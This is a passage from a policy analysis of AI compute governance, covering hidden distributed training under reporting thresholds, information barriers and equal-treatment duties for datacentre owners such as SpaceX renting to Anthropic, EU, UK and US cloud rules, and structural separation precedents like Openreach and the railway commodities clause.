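The last column is lower than the threshold in the two larger runs because spreading out the work wastes much of it. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for far longer than is efficient. In the largest run, the first problem and related losses leave 39% of the computing useful, and the second leaves 21% of that:

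0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 0.08

The hidden network therefore does about 12 times as much computing as a single datacentre would need to train an equally good model. Its hardware would cost $3.8 billion, compared with the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX once all the capacity is delivered. But the model would only be as good as one trained in a single datacentre with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Current training methods would produce a better model than GPT-4 with the same amount of computing, but probably not one that could compete with the most advanced models.

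These figures are uncertain, especially for the largest run. Covenant-72B, the biggest model anyone had publicly trained with a DiLoCo method, used about 200 times less computing than California's threshold. Rahman took his main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to up to 250 times that number. More cautious assumptions about compressing data between sites would roughly halve the useful computing in one set-up with 2,000 sites. He also assumed the developer had enough good training data, which may not be true at that scale.

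Hidden training is an unattractive way for leading commercial developers to avoid a datacentre owner's attention. They would still need large datacentres to serve their customers, and they would get a worse model for the same money. Hidden training is more of a concern with a group that wants a dangerous model and has no public business. Checks by datacentre owners would miss such a group because it rents from none of them.

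A developer could instead rent from several owners and keep each part of a run below the reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that this soon becomes impractical, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, the developer would need more than ten suppliers with large clusters. But a run slightly over the threshold might need only two or three suppliers, and Anthropic already has four.

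Rahman considers internet monitoring almost useless against hidden sites, because each one could use less bandwidth than an average American household connection. He recommends inspections at short notice. He also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, because a network of hundreds or thousands of sites needs many staff. He would make owners register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. This rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half.

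Rahman also recommends a register of AI chips that can prove their location, and he expects it to work well against private groups and moderately well against states. Today's chips lack this feature, and manufacturers can add it only to those with suitable firmware. Many chips already sold will therefore stay untraceable for as long as they work.

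## Rules on information and equal treatment

Rules on information and equal treatment let a company keep both its datacentres and its AI models, but restrict how it behaves. An information barrier limits which employees may see a tenant's data and what they may use it for. An equal-treatment duty forbids the owner to favour its own models, or one tenant over another, when it sets prices, allocates chips or ends contracts. Both kinds of rule leave the owner in control of the machines, so they work only if somebody can detect and punish a breach.

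### How an information barrier works

Banks use information barriers to stop staff who advise on a confidential takeover from tipping off colleagues who trade shares. To build a similar barrier, a datacentre owner would first list the records it holds on its tenants and the jobs that require each one. It would then put the people in those jobs in a separate unit from its model developers, with their own managers and bonuses that don't depend on sales of the company's models.

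Computer systems enforce the separation. The model developers' accounts can't open tenants' records, and the software logs who opened each record, when and for what reason. Engineers also remember what they have seen, so anyone moving from the datacentre unit to the model team first has to spend some time on other work. After six months, most knowledge of a tenant's training schedule would be useless, but a good training technique could stay valuable for longer.

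An outside monitor checks the logs, interviews staff and reports to a regulator or to the tenants. The company usually pays the monitor, so it shouldn't be able to dismiss the monitor without the regulator's consent. Penalties can include dismissal for the employee and a fixed payment to the tenant for each breach, so the tenant doesn't have to prove how much it lost. In the earlier calculation of when misuse is worthwhile, monitoring raises the chance of detection and penalties raise the loss from being caught.

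Some evidence of how companies do this comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large online platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that gatekeepers typically restrict access to business customers' data, train their employees and run internal audits. At one of them, the legal team inspects a random sample of data requests every week.

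The document doesn't give the size of the sample, but a calculation with invented figures shows why it matters. If lawyers inspect 5% of requests and an employee makes ten improper ones, the chance that they inspect at least one is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

With 50 improper requests, the chance rises to 92%. The lawyers would still have to recognise a request as improper. Sampling also misses employees who already have access for their work and talk to others about what they learn.

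### Who may see a tenant's records

At a company such as SpaceX, a strict barrier might look like this:

| Record | Staff who need it | What the owner's model developers may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for future capacity | Sales staff and construction planners | The number of chips available to them, and the date |
| Chip-hours and invoices | Billing staff and accountants | Nothing |
| Power readings | Site engineers | Warnings that affect their own machines |
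| Fault reports | Repair technicians and the manufacturer | The fault and its remedy, without the tenant's name or the time |
| Network and storage traffic | Network and security engineers | Warnings of an attack that could reach their own machines |
| Customer lists from a managed model service | Support and billing staff for that service | Nothing, and the same applies to staff who sell the owner's models |
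| Prompts flagged for abuse | A small review team | Nothing |

Fault reports are hard to write rules for because Claude and Grok run on the same kinds of chip. If SpaceX's technicians found a failing batch of network cards in Anthropic's servers, it would be wasteful to let cards from the same batch ruin a Grok training run. The technicians can pass on the fix without revealing what Anthropic was running at the time.

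Decisions about capacity can also reveal a tenant's plans. If planners tell the Grok team in March that 100,000 chips will become free in June, the team can probably guess which tenant is leaving. The owner could tell its own developers and outside customers about free capacity at the same time, but the owner would then have less time to plan.

### A chief executive on both sides

An information barrier inside one company works only below the first manager responsible for both sides. At SpaceX that is Elon Musk, its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He has to decide how many datacentres to build and how many chips to keep for Grok, which he can't do without knowing something about the tenants' plans.

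The usual remedy is to give senior managers only totals. That works for a cloud company with thousands of customers, but Anthropic dominates SpaceX's small group of AI tenants. A graph of their total power use would therefore mostly show Anthropic's.

SpaceX could instead give the datacentre unit its own board, with independent directors who approve contracts and settle disputes over capacity. Musk would receive quarterly financial results but no technical records. The unit would log every request from his office and send the log to the monitor. But he could dismiss employees who refused him or block their promotion, so they would need the right to appeal to the monitor. A chief executive who is also the chief technical officer would find these limits especially hard to accept, because he directs the engineering on both sides.

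Existing American law doesn't fill this gap. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations. SpaceX owns both the datacentres and Grok, and Musk holds no office at Anthropic, so the ban doesn't apply.

A chief executive who sees both businesses might also compete less hard. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships, argues in ProMarket that SpaceX could gain leverage over Anthropic by supplying it, but could also avoid competing directly with a customer that pays it so much. An information barrier wouldn't prevent this weaker competition, because Musk can learn how much Anthropic's rent is worth from the published accounts.

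### The EU rule on business users' data

Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act comes closest to a general information barrier for cloud companies. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business users to compete with them. The ban covers data that these users or their customers generate or provide while using the gatekeeper's platform or supporting services.

The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), defines this data broadly enough to include what a gatekeeper can infer from its users' commercial activity. Readings of a tenant's power use would therefore probably count, as would its prompts and weights. The preamble specifically mentions data from customers' use of cloud services, although it lets gatekeepers use combined data for supporting services such as analytics.

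The preamble also applies the duty to the gatekeeper as a whole, not only to the unit that competes with its customers. A chief executive who used a tenant's figures to plan a competing model would break the rule even if no model developer saw them. Article 6(2) bans the use of data but doesn't prescribe a particular barrier, so each gatekeeper decides how to keep its managers from breaking the rule.

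The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026) reports that the Commission had fined three companies by late 2026: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million. Apple's fine concerned its app store, and Meta's the way it obtained consent to use personal data. The staff document of April 2026 describes talks with gatekeepers about Article 6(2) but records no decision that any of them had broken it.

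The European Commission reports evidence that its scrutiny has deterred gatekeepers from problematic behaviour, but it names no company or practice, and much of its information on safeguards comes from the gatekeepers. Many respondents to its consultation on this rule wanted stronger enforcement. Several mentioned cloud companies in particular, because these companies can collect so much data about businesses that compete with them.

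### The US rule on telephone records

American telephone companies have been subject to a similar rule since 1996. Section 222 of the Communications Act protects "customer proprietary network information", which includes the type, technical set-up, destination, location and amount of use of a customer's service, and the details on the bill. Without the customer's consent, a company may generally use records that identify the customer only to provide the service that generated them, with exceptions for purposes such as billing and preventing fraud.

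The law also covers telephone companies that depend on one another's networks. A carrier that receives confidential information from another carrier to provide a service may use it only for that purpose, not for its own marketing. A similar rule for datacentres would cover chip-hours, cluster layouts and traffic volumes. It would close the gap that Dinneen and Vagle found in standard AI contracts, which may protect content but not metadata.

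The Federal Communications Commission applied the rule to Verizon in 2008. When a customer switched to a cable company's telephone service and kept the same number, the cable company had to ask Verizon to transfer the number. Verizon used these requests to identify customers who were about to leave, and offered them discounts and gift cards to stay. The commission ordered Verizon to stop, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2009.

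The cable companies could prove what Verizon was doing because it contacted their new customers. A cloud company would leave similar evidence if it used its records to win back a business customer from Claude, but not if it used a tenant's power readings to time a model launch.

Regulators could also copy Section 222's rule on combined data. A local telephone company that wants to use combined, anonymous customer data for other purposes must offer the same data to other carriers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A datacentre owner might have to share with its tenants any combined figures about them that it gave its own model developers. If it had only a few large tenants, however, those figures could reveal one tenant's secrets to the others.

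Regulators also require an officer of each telephone company to certify every year that the company has procedures to comply with the rules. The rules apply only to telecommunications services, so they don't cover renting out AI chips.

### The firewall between Google and ITA Software

In 2011 Google bought ITA Software for $700 million. ITA's program QPX searched airline fares and seats for many travel websites, and Google was planning its own flight search. Those websites would then depend on a competitor that could see how they used the software, much as Anthropic depends on SpaceX.

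The US Department of Justice allowed Google's purchase of ITA on conditions that lasted five years. Google had to build an internal firewall to prevent unauthorised use of confidential information from ITA's customers. It also had to keep licensing QPX on commercially reasonable terms and spend about as much on developing it as ITA had. The settlement gave competitors a formal way to complain if they thought Google was acting unfairly.

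The combination of duties matters because a firewall alone would have let Google raise the price of QPX or let it become outdated. No enforcement action over the firewall is publicly known, which could mean that Google complied or that its customers couldn't see a breach. Google launched its flight search in September 2011, months after buying ITA, and competed with ITA's customers for nearly the whole period.

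A regulator would need an occasion to impose a similar settlement. The department could set conditions because Google was buying a company. SpaceX had already merged with xAI when it signed its first contract with Anthropic, and that contract was an ordinary rental with no purchase for a regulator to approve. Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm could have provided an occasion, but Nvidia abandoned the deal before anyone could test a firewall.

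### Equal treatment when chips are scarce

A law or contract needs to impose duties on price, priority and notice to stop an owner from overcharging its tenants or giving its own models the best chips, because an information barrier doesn't prevent either.

A rule of equal prices sounds simple but does little when the owner is also a user. Suppose that an owner raises its hourly rent from $10 to $15 a chip for everyone, including its own model team. A tenant with 100,000 chips then pays this much more in a 30-day month:

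$5 × 100,000 × 24 × 30 = $360 million

The owner's model team pays the same rent as its rivals, but that money stays inside the company. The company gives up outside rent on any chips it keeps for itself, whatever price it charges its own team. A regulator would therefore have to compare the rent rivals pay with the owner's costs or with prices elsewhere, which is difficult when contracts are secret and the market changes quickly.

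Priority means who gets chips first and who loses them when something fails. Suppose a tenant has 200,000 chips at a site and the owner has 100,000, and a power failure takes out 60,000. An equal percentage cut would take 40,000 chips from the tenant and 20,000 from the owner. That could still be unfair if the tenant is in the middle of a training run and the owner is running only small experiments. The tenant could ask for an exception, but it would have to tell the owner what it was training.

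New chips are even harder to allocate fairly, because there is no existing share to preserve. If the owner and two tenants each want the next 50,000 chips in one connected cluster, two of them must wait. An auction favours the owner, which would be paying itself. A queue is fairer, but the owner learns first when chips will arrive and could place its own order before telling anyone. An outside monitor could keep the queue and publish delivery dates to everyone at once.

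Equal notice periods, like equal prices, can affect the two sides unequally. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic set the same 90 days' notice for both companies, but SpaceX can find a new tenant for its chips more easily than Anthropic can find another huge cluster. A fairer rule might require a year's notice if the owner wanted the chips for its own models, or let the tenant finish a training run.

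Longer notice could also reduce the supply of chips. If SpaceX had to give a year's notice before reclaiming capacity for Grok, it might leave some chips idle or charge more for them. Applying the rule only to very large tenants, which would struggle most to move, would limit this effect.

### Nvidia's incentive to favour its investments

A supplier can have reasons to discriminate even if it develops no competing model. Jing notes that Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips and owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and the datacentre company CoreWeave. Demand for Nvidia's best chips exceeds supply, so it could help these companies by delivering to them first or charging them less. She knows of no public evidence that it has done so.

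Scarcity makes the incentive stronger. If Nvidia can sell every chip at the same price, it loses no sales by sending 50,000 of them early to a company it partly owns. If it owns 3% of that company and the early delivery raises the company's value by $2 billion, Nvidia's stake gains $60 million.

Jing goes further and argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour these companies. That is too strong, because directors of American companies have wide discretion and could reasonably decide that other customers' trust is worth more. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips but also design their own, so they could respond to unfair treatment by buying fewer. Nvidia has also invested in developers that compete with each other, so favouring one could harm another.

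The French competition authority has investigated Nvidia and warned that its dominance could allow it to discriminate between customers, according to *The real winners of the AI Race* (2025), by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. The authority had brought no charges at the time of writing. SOMO found that 11 of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups used Nvidia's chips. An equal-treatment duty on datacentre owners alone would therefore miss any discrimination by chip suppliers.

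### European and British cloud rules in December 2026

The Digital Markets Act doesn't yet cover any company's cloud service. On 25 June 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that it should designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gatekeeper services. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) acknowledges that neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission relied instead on their size, how hard it is for customers to switch, and their growing role in AI.

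Reuters reported on 30 November that a final decision was due within weeks and would add new conditions for both companies (CNA, *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*). Its sources gave no details of the conditions. The companies would have six months after the decision to comply, until about mid-2027. A separate investigation is examining whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services.

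If designation went ahead, Article 6(2) would apply to two of Anthropic's four large suppliers. Google Cloud isn't part of the investigation, although Google is already a gatekeeper for other services and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing power in the cloud. SpaceX isn't a gatekeeper for any service. The Act also covers only services offered to users in the EU. It would clearly cover a French developer such as Mistral if it rented from Azure, but might not cover an American company training a model in an American datacentre.

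The EU Data Act, which has applied to cloud companies since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave them. Customers can be required to give no more than two months' notice before starting a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch itself, but they may still charge penalties for ending a contract early.

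These rights would help a developer with a long cloud contract, but they don't stop the owner from ending it. The Data Act covers services that give customers in the EU access to a shared, flexible pool of computing. SpaceX's lease of a whole site in Tennessee to an American company probably meets neither condition. The Act also doesn't create spare capacity elsewhere or forbid an owner to use what it learns about a tenant.

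In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose conduct rules on companies it designates as having "strategic market status". In July 2025, an independent group within the CMA recommended that it consider designating AWS and Microsoft for their cloud services. In March 2026, the CMA decided not to open strategic market status investigations into them for the time being. It accepted voluntary promises on data-transfer fees and making the two clouds work together, with a review after six months, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026).

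The CMA investigated Microsoft's business software instead and proposed in October to designate it. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The case is mainly about how Microsoft's software licences affect competition. Neither that case nor the voluntary promises would stop a datacentre owner from using a tenant's data to improve its own AI.

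### When general competition law could apply

The United States has no cloud law comparable to Article 6(2), so a tenant would have to rely on general antitrust law. In 1985 the Supreme Court held in *Aspen Skiing* that a monopolist could be liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a competitor. The Court narrowed that possibility in *Trinko* in 2004. As Jing explains, a competitor now has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business only to harm that competitor.

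SpaceX would have two strong defences if it took its chips back from Anthropic. It isn't a monopolist in AI computing, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon own far more, and it could explain that it needed the chips for Grok. Antitrust law also doesn't generally forbid a company to study its customers' records. The FTC has broader power to challenge unfair methods of competition, but it would have to bring a case and prove that SpaceX had misused the records.

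American policy has also become less favourable to new cases against AI companies. Under the Biden administration, the FTC began investigating Microsoft's cloud and software licensing. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review investigations from that period so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation.

Under European competition law, a dominant company generally has to supply a competitor only if access is indispensable to that competitor, a test set by the *Bronner* judgment of 1998. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) therefore calls computing infrastructure only "quasi-essential", because a developer without it can still operate, but with a worse product. In its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the test for platforms that a dominant company has opened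 to others. A tenant would still have to prove that the owner was dominant, which would be hard with SpaceX.

The table applies these rules to the companies that rent computing to AI developers:

| Rule | Amazon and Microsoft | Google | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on using business users' data | From about mid-2027 if designated, for services within the Act's reach | Not for its cloud | No |
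| EU right to switch cloud | Yes, for customers in the EU | Yes, for customers in the EU | Probably not for its known leases |
| UK cloud measures | Voluntary promises on fees and compatibility | No | No |
| US antitrust law | Only if a tenant or agency proves a violation | The same | The same |

For now, Anthropic's main protection against SpaceX is whatever terms it has negotiated. A lease can include the same safeguards as a law: separate staff, access logs, a monitor, a fixed payment for each breach and a longer notice period. OpenAI reportedly won stronger protections in its new contract for Grok Build. But a contract protects only the tenant that signs it, and a smaller developer that urgently needs a cluster would have less power to demand such terms.

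## Separating datacentre ownership from model development

Even under a strict contract, SpaceX would gain if Grok overtook Claude. Separation is meant to weaken or remove that motive by limiting how far one company can run both businesses. In the mildest form, the company publishes separate accounts for its datacentres and its models, including what its model team pays for chips. A stronger form puts the datacentres in a subsidiary that the parent company still owns but that has its own staff and directors. The strongest form, structural separation, bans common ownership of the two businesses.

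### Openreach, a separate company inside BT

BT sells broadband to British households and also owns the network that competitors such as Sky and Vodafone rent to reach their own customers. In 2005 it agreed to run this network through a division called Openreach. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, later decided that a division wasn't independent enough. Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) explains that BT still made major investment decisions for the whole group, so it could build the network that best suited its own retail business.

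In July 2016 BT offered to strengthen the division, but Ofcom considered the offer inadequate. Under it, BT's chief executive and finance chief would have stayed closely involved in running Openreach and could have seen confidential information that competitors gave Openreach when it consulted them about new investments.

BT then agreed in March 2017 to create Openreach Limited, a subsidiary with 32,000 employees. Most of its directors are independent of BT, and its articles of association require it to serve all its customers' interests equally. Openreach's chief executive may discuss only certain matters with BT's chief executive and must report on those conversations to the Openreach board every month. When BT employees receive competitors' confidential information under an exemption, BT must record their names and share the list with Ofcom.

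BT still sets Openreach's overall budget. If it rejects an investment that Openreach wants, on the grounds that the investment could harm BT as a whole, it has to tell Ofcom. BT also still owns the network, although Openreach controls it. Ofcom had first proposed transferring the network to Openreach, but accepted that dividing shared equipment could be expensive and complex, and that a transfer might affect BT's ability to support its pension scheme.

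According to Sharecast's *BT must legally separate Openreach, Ofcom rules*, Ofcom decided against a full split because it expected a subsidiary to bring the greatest improvements in the shortest time. BT called full separation disproportionate and objected even to the cost of setting up a subsidiary, according to ITPro's *Ofcom*. BT finished transferring the staff in October 2018, more than two years after its first offer.

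The companies appear to have followed the rules. In September 2025, Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), which the regulator keeps up to date, described the arrangements as working well, with few breaches in the previous year and no new formal investigations. BT's and Openreach's own monitoring offices count the breaches, but an Ofcom unit examines their reports and can interview staff.

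It is harder to tell whether separation improved broadband. *Ofcom sets out full-fibre plans* (Mann, 2026) reports that full-fibre networks reached 78% of British homes by March 2026, up from 6% in 2018. But coverage was still below 25% in 2021, when Ofcom introduced rules to encourage competing networks, and Ofcom credits those rules for the growth. Competitors can use Openreach's ducts and poles at cost-based prices, and the industry has invested £3 billion to £6 billion a year (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom sets out regulation to push UK gigabit broadband to ‘final phase’*). Two competitors, CityFibre and Nexfibre, reach 4.5 million and 5.5 million premises respectively (TelecomTV, *Ofcom finds even ground with FTTX update*).

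Openreach is still much larger than either. BT's full-fibre network covered 24.1 million premises by November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *BT Group see UK FTTP coverage top 24.1 million premises*). Eight years after the subsidiary took over, Ofcom therefore still restricts discounts that could discourage competitors from building. In September 2026 it blocked one of Openreach's proposed price cuts (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom set precedent by banning price cut on Openreach's UK broadband lines*).

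### The railways that owned coal mines

American law went further with the railways. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) describes how railways in the coal regions of Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey bought mines, often with encouragement from the states, while also carrying coal for independent mines that competed with their own. A committee of the House of Representatives warned in 1893 that two producers can't compete when one controls the other's price and output.

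Congress responded with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906. From May 1908, a railway could not carry goods across state lines if it had mined or made them, or had any interest in them. The law exempted supplies for the railway's own use. It also exempted timber, because some railways existed only to carry their owners' timber and might have gone bankrupt under the ban.

The government sued six railways that had kept their coal businesses, and the Supreme Court spent more than a decade deciding what the clause meant. In 1909 it upheld the law but left two large gaps. A railway could carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before loading it, and it could own shares in a genuinely separate coal company.

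Later rulings narrowed those gaps. In 1911 the Court decided that a railway broke the law if it used its shares to run a coal company as one of its own departments. In 1915 it examined a contract between a railway and a coal company that shared directors and an office building. The coal company's president was also the railway's vice president, and the contract effectively stopped the coal company from dealing with anyone else. The Court concluded that the two companies were not trading at arm's length. In 1920 it ordered the separation of a railway and a coal company that belonged to the same holding company.

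Khan notes that some doubted whether the law had worked, because railways still dominated the coal industry. One explanation was that J.P. Morgan and other large banks had found ways to control both businesses. The railway ban is therefore better evidence of how owners get around separation than of its benefits. A law that separated SpaceX's datacentres from Grok would need to cover shared executives, shared investors and exclusive contracts from the start.

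### The case for separation

Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argues that a dominant platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with businesses that depend on it, because it can favour its own products or copy what it learns from those businesses' data. She considers rules on behaviour too weak because regulators struggle to find out what these companies do internally. Makan Delrahim, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, admitted in 2018 that agencies found information barriers and equal-treatment promises hard to monitor and enforce.

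Rules that rely on complaints also require a business to notice unfair treatment and challenge a company it can't do without. Khan gives the example of Bloomberg, which complained in 2011 that the cable company Comcast had grouped its news channel unfavourably. Comcast had promised fair treatment when it bought the broadcaster NBC, but the regulator took more than two years to decide. An AI developer that waited that long for access to chips could miss several generations of models.

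Khan therefore doubts that separate subsidiaries would be enough, especially where a platform could misuse information. She would put the burden on dominant platforms to show that their subsidiaries don't harm competition. She also recommends reviewing any separation every two or three years, because technology markets change quickly.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and propose separating cloud computing from models and applications. Cloud companies would then sell computing much as a utility sells electricity. They would have no models of their own to favour, and Narechania and Sitaraman expect they would have more reason to improve their cloud services.

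They prefer separation mainly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can usually tell whether a cloud company owns a model developer, but it has to examine prices, queues and contracts to enforce equal treatment. They also want equal-treatment rules, since a separated cloud company could still refuse or overcharge a customer.

### The replies

Separation could make AI less efficient. Google designs its own chips, builds datacentres for them and trains Gemini on them, so its engineers can adapt each part to the others. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might want to keep chips and clouds together, and suggest separating both from model development. Under that arrangement, Google would still lose the link between its chip designers and its model developers.

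Anthropic's use of Google's and Amazon's chips suggests that separate companies can keep many of these benefits. Separation would also make it less risky for Anthropic's engineers to share technical details with both suppliers, because neither would still have a competing model.

Separation could also raise prices. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $4 to provide and every company adds 50% to its costs. A company that owns both the chip and the model would charge its customers $6. If the businesses were separate, the chip's owner would charge the developer $6, and the developer would charge its customers $9. The extra cost would fall on Grok, while little would change for SpaceX's tenants, because Anthropic already pays SpaceX's profit margin.

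A more serious concern is that separation might lead companies to build fewer datacentres. SpaceX says it can move rented capacity back to its own projects, but a company without a model couldn't do that if its tenants left. Khan accepts that separation could reduce a platform's investment, but she expects more innovation from the businesses that depend on it. That trade-off is less attractive in AI, where developers are mainly short of chips, so slower construction would hurt the tenants that separation is meant to protect.

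Rent alone may be enough to pay for new datacentres. SpaceX's tenants pay it billions of dollars a month, and CoreWeave has grown into a large datacentre owner without developing a frontier model. Openreach kept building after it became a subsidiary, though it was under pressure from competing networks and a regulator that wanted more fibre.

The hardest problem is deciding which companies and activities a ban should cover. Khan's proposal applies to dominant platforms, and Narechania and Sitaraman name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the companies that dominate the cloud. SpaceX owns much less computing than Google, so a ban limited to dominant companies might not cover it, even though Anthropic relies heavily on SpaceX's computing.

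The four companies would also lose different things:

- Google would have to separate its cloud from Gemini. It also uses large models to choose advertisements and improve search, and Epoch AI considers such systems highly profitable, so a ban on all model development would affect far more than Gemini.
- Amazon and Microsoft have less advanced laboratories and could probably give them up more easily. But a strict ban might also force both of them, and Google, to sell their investments in Anthropic.
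- SpaceX would have to split a business in which Grok and the tenants use the same sites.

The wording of a ban could also have unwanted effects. If the ban applied only to developers that rent chips to competitors, SpaceX could comply by evicting Anthropic and using every chip for Grok. If it applied to every developer that owns a datacentre, Anthropic could not build its own datacentres.

Companies also look for gaps in definitions. Khan describes a 1956 American law that separated banking from other businesses but covered only groups with at least two banks. By 1970 the six largest banks had each formed a group with only one bank, and Congress had to extend the law.

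### What each degree would change at SpaceX

| Degree | What would move | Who would control the datacentres | Risk that would fall most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Nothing physical; Grok's use of chips would appear as a cost | Musk and SpaceX's managers | Hidden subsidies for Grok |
| Separate subsidiary | Site staff, tenant contracts and technical records | A mostly independent board, within a budget set by SpaceX | Misuse of tenants' information and unfair allocation of chips |
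| Ban on common ownership | The datacentres or Grok, to a company with different owners | The new datacentre company's owners | Copying from tenants, or cutting them off, to help Grok |

SpaceX's AI division combines rent from tenants with income from its own AI products. Separate accounts would show whether rent was paying for Grok's training and how much of each site Grok used, but they wouldn't stop anyone from reading Anthropic's power figures. Detailed accounts could even reveal more about Anthropic to the public, because it pays most of the rent.

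A subsidiary like Openreach would employ the technicians, administrators and sales staff who deal with tenants. SpaceX could still own the chips and buildings, but the subsidiary's board would decide who used them. Musk would lose routine access to tenants' plans but keep considerable influence, because he could refuse to fund a new site that Anthropic wanted and spend the money on Grok. BT has to report such refusals to Ofcom, but no American regulator has a similar role in AI computing.

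A full separation would require SpaceX to put the datacentres in one company and Grok in another. Grok's company would then rent space at Colossus II under a contract, as Anthropic and Reflection AI do. Undoing the February 2026 merger would not be enough, because xAI owned both Colossus and Grok before it.

Who owns the two companies would matter as much as the legal split. If SpaceX gave its existing shareholders shares in both companies, Musk would own a large part of each. The railway cases suggest that a court or regulator should look at who actually controls the companies. A strict law would require Musk to sell his shares in one of them, or at least give up his votes and any management role there.

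Separation would also have to limit contracts between the two companies. A long lease that gave Grok's developer first choice of every new chip would preserve much of its present advantage. The Supreme Court noted a similar problem in 1920, when railways could use exclusive contracts to achieve what the law stopped them from doing through ownership.

If the separation worked, the datacentre company would have no model to improve with Anthropic's techniques and no reason to reclaim chips for Grok. It would also depend heavily on Anthropic's rent. The risk of a race between owner and tenant would fall too, because the company reading the power meters would no longer be developing competing models.

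### What a neutral owner would still control

A new owner would inherit the meters, repair staff and physical access to servers. It could still see when Anthropic was training a model, and its administrators could do whatever SpaceX's can do now. Tenants would still need encryption of data during use and limits on access, because a dishonest employee could sell model weights to a competitor, and a thief who reached the shared systems could attack several tenants.

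These dangers would be greatest if one neutral host served every developer. A developer that uses several suppliers limits what each one can see, but a single host would see all of its work. The host could also compare training runs across all developers, which no current supplier can do.

A host with no model of its own would still have power over the industry. It could raise rents or decide which developer got the next large cluster. A government could also stop any developer's work with a single order to the host. Separation would therefore need to leave several independent owners, with equal-treatment rules for any that became dominant.

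Investors could bring back some of the conflict of interest, as the banks did with coal and railways. For example, CoreWeave has no competing frontier model, but Nvidia, one of its shareholders, may soon have one. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview with the analyst Harrison Rolfes, mentions reports that Nvidia is developing open models to compete directly with Anthropic.

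### Reducing dependence without separation

A developer can reduce its dependence on a rival without waiting for a new law. Each option costs money or time:

| Option | Current example | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | OpenAI rents from CoreWeave and Oracle | Market rent, often with a long commitment | Short if chips are free; otherwise the time needed to build |
| Several suppliers | Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Several large contracts, and software for different chips | Depends on when each supplier's sites open |
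| Developer's own datacentre | xAI built Colossus before joining SpaceX | Billions of dollars in advance | About two years for 100 megawatts by the industry benchmark; 122 days for the first Colossus cluster |
| Public compute | The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC | Taxpayers pay most of it | Political approval and funding, then construction |

Neutral hosts are the simplest replacement, but they may not have enough chips. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's capacity at 850 megawatts, less than half of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Other specialist clouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, are smaller. A developer could use several of them together to serve customers, but could not easily train a frontier model that way.

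Using several suppliers protects a developer if one of them cuts it off or finishes a site late. Rolfes told Morningstar that this gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller developers have. He also distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits. If new sites open late, Anthropic has to limit customers' use, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing. It may then have to stay with a supplier it would prefer to leave.

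Owning the datacentre gives a developer the most control but requires a lot of money upfront. SpaceX's AI business needed $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025, about the same as four months of Anthropic's rent at full rates. The two sums buy different amounts of computing, but they suggest that a developer that can borrow enough might save money by building. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

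A developer that borrows to build datacentres can become dependent on its lender. According to Rolfes, Nvidia guarantees large debts so that OpenAI can build datacentres, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return. OpenAI then controls more of its own sites but has less freedom to switch chip suppliers.

Public compute has mostly served researchers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites BigScience, a research collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on public supercomputers. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a public cloud could also restrain private companies' prices. They warn that the proposed American programme might buy capacity from the large cloud companies and so strengthen them. Its planners published the proposal in January 2023, and in 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman were still discussing what the programme would look like if Congress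 funded it.

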